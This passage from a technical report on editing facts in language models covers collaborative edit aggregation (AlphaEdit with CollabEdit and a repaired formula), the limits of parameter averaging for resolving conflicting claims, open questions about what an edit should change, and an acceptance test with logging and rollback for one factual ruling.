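Their solution relies on the parties to notice and report failed edits. The server then keeps one request from each conflicting pair, for example the first to arrive, and the party that sent it strengthens the edit with related facts. Across 1,000 conflicts, this raised how often the model gave the selected answer from 37% to 78%. But choosing by arrival order is as arbitrary here as last-write-wins, and the definition would miss a three-way conflict like the one over the film.

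#### When protected edits collapse

Sugawara and Okada showed in October 2026 that combining AlphaEdit with CollabEdit can fail badly, even though AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge better than MEMIT. They divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties.

| How the edits were made | Edits that succeeded | Neighboring facts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One editor using AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 64.4% |
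| AlphaEdit with CollabEdit's formula | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| AlphaEdit with simple averaging | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| AlphaEdit with the repaired formula | 94.7% | 66.4% |

The problem grew with the number of parties. With CollabEdit's formula, the success rate was 93.8% for two parties and 87.3% for five. Simple averaging left more neighboring facts unchanged than the other methods did, but only because it barely made the edits.

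The collapse happens because the last part of AlphaEdit's formula is different, so CollabEdit's first bracket no longer cancels it. The combined change also leaves the null space, so it can affect protected knowledge. Each party's change ends with a multiplication by P, the matrix that restricts it to the null space, but the server then multiplies by another matrix. This can move the result outside the null space unless the order of the two multiplications makes no difference. The researchers measured about 14% of the combined change outside the null space, although each party's own change had stayed inside it.

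The repair uses a formula that matches AlphaEdit. Each party sends PAᵢP, where Aᵢ summarizes the keys of its edits, and the server calculates

Δ = [Σᵢ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)](Σᵢ PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹

Here β is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and I is the identity matrix. Sugawara and Okada prove that this exactly matches central editing if every party calculates its keys from the same state of the model. That condition fails when an edit changes several layers, because changes to lower layers alter the keys in higher ones. When they edited only one layer, the gap in success rate almost disappeared. The repair also worked on a second model, but both models had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include conflicting edits.

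#### Why averaging parameters does not merge beliefs

Even a perfect method of combining edits does not settle a dispute. Suppose eleven copies of the model are each edited to match one user's report about the film, and each copy scores a claim +1 for yes and −1 for no. If averaging the parameters also averaged the scores, the averages would be 5/11 for "won A", 1/11 for "won B" and −5/11 for "won both". The averaged model would output yes for "won A" and "won B" but no for "won both", the same contradiction that the majority vote produces.

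Real models are less predictable than this, because their answers do not change in proportion to their parameters. But averaging does not enforce the constraint, whereas belief merging is limited to accounts that satisfy it.

More sophisticated formulas do not enforce the constraint either. If two requests have the same key but residuals r₁ and r₂, MEMIT moves the value by (r₁ + r₂)s/(1 + 2s). When s is large, this is close to the average of the two requested changes, which might not correspond to either answer. CollabEdit would reproduce this result.

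Averaging can also help restore abilities that a model loses when it is trained on new facts. Fu and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then averaged its parameters with those of the original. The score on conversational question answering recovered from 64 to 75, while the success rate of the edits fell from 99.8% to 97.0%. The researchers did not use averaging to choose between contradictory claims.

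### What should an edit change?

Hase and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that it is often unclear what a rational model should believe after an edit. Several coherent answers may fit the edit, as in the example of Obama and Trudeau as compatriots. Denying that the film won B creates the same problem, because either another film won it or none did.

The right conclusion can also depend on what the model already believed, so two rational models could respond differently to the same edit. Some consequences are only probable. If scientists discover a new animal and the model learns that it has a backbone, the probability that the animal is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. It is also unclear what counts as a model's confidence. It could be the 95% probability the model assigns to an answer or its written statement that it is 95% sure, and an edit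 could change one without the other.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different authors in different contexts, and an edit might affect only some of these imitations.

The provider could spell out the consequences in advance. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about each false fact to settle questions that the fact left open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year. In the film example, the provider could write that the film won A, that a named rival won B, and that the film therefore did not win both.

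Another reply, which Hase and colleagues attribute to a 2023 paper by Pinter and Elhadad, is that developers should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge. They could instead update the documents a model searches, although these might then conflict with its parameters. Hase and colleagues still consider editing necessary, and they built their artificial world so that researchers could test edits against known right answers.

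The objection is strongest against a general-purpose editor that works out every consequence by itself. It matters less for a ruling with a short list of claims and explicit constraints, because these already specify what must change. Where the evidence leaves something open, such as who else won prize B, the model can answer that this is unknown.

Another reason for caution about the published numbers is that most experiments replace true facts with false ones, as Hase and colleagues point out. They cite a 2021 finding that this is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, which is what providers want to do.

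### An acceptance test for the film

Before releasing the changed model, the provider should ask it and the old one the same questions. Most of the types of question come from existing tests of model editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. Testers then ask the edited model for the new sibling's profession, for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), and for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. They also check that the model's answer about Prince's mother has not changed.

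For the ruling that the film won only A, the test could look like this.

| Test | Example | Right answer | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | "Did it win A?", "Did it win B?" and "Did it win both?" | Yes, no, no | Any wrong answer |
| Rephrasings | "Did it take home prize B?", or the same question using the film's original title | No | Any wrong answer in 300 questions |
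| Implied facts | "How many of the two prizes did it win?" | One | Any answer that implies it won B or lost A |
| Reversed questions | "Which films won both prizes that year?" | A list without this film | The film appears on the list |
| Unrelated facts | The film's director, or another film that really did win both prizes | Same as before | More changes than between two runs of the old model |
| General abilities | Tests of reasoning, grammar and general knowledge | Same scores as before | A drop larger than normal variation |
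| Use of evidence | A reliable page and an unreliable one about a different film | The reliable page's answer | More errors than the old model makes |

The testers should ask the three direct questions both together and in separate conversations. When the questions are asked in one conversation, the model may adjust each answer to match its earlier ones. That can't happen for users who ask only one question each.

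The test uses 300 rephrasings because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly. The questions should resemble those users ask, and some should come from people who did not make the edit, since a developer could otherwise train the model on the test. The provider can test general abilities with existing benchmarks. *MetaKE* (2026) uses MMLU along with tests of sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and inference.

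The provider should also have someone argue with the model. The model should keep to the ruling when a user merely insists that the film won both prizes, but take a new official list seriously if a user provides one.

If the model gets an implied fact wrong, the provider can add that fact to the edit and rerun the whole test. If the edit has damaged unrelated facts or abilities, the provider should discard it and put the ruling in the shared store. The store needs the same test, because the search may find the entry for a direct question but miss it for a reversed one. If neither method passes, the provider can have the model answer that its information about the prizes is under review.

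### Logging and rollback

In its record of the ruling, the provider should include the exact claims it wrote into the model, the model version, the method and the test results. For a weight edit, it should also save the numerical change and a copy of the parameters from before the edit. Otherwise, someone who later finds the model crediting the film with prize B again cannot tell whether the ruling was wrong, the edit failed or a later edit undid it.

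Before release, the provider should test the rollback by subtracting the change from a copy of the model and checking that the copy gives the same answers as the old model. If it does not, the provider should block the release. Writing the old answer back with a new edit is a poor substitute for subtracting the change, as the round-trip experiment showed.

If the provider must reverse a ruling after adding many others, the safest method is to restore the saved parameters and reapply every later edit that still stands. This takes longer than subtracting the edit, but it avoids leaving behind edits that depended on the removed one. The provider should then repeat the acceptance test for those later rulings too, starting with any that concern the same film.
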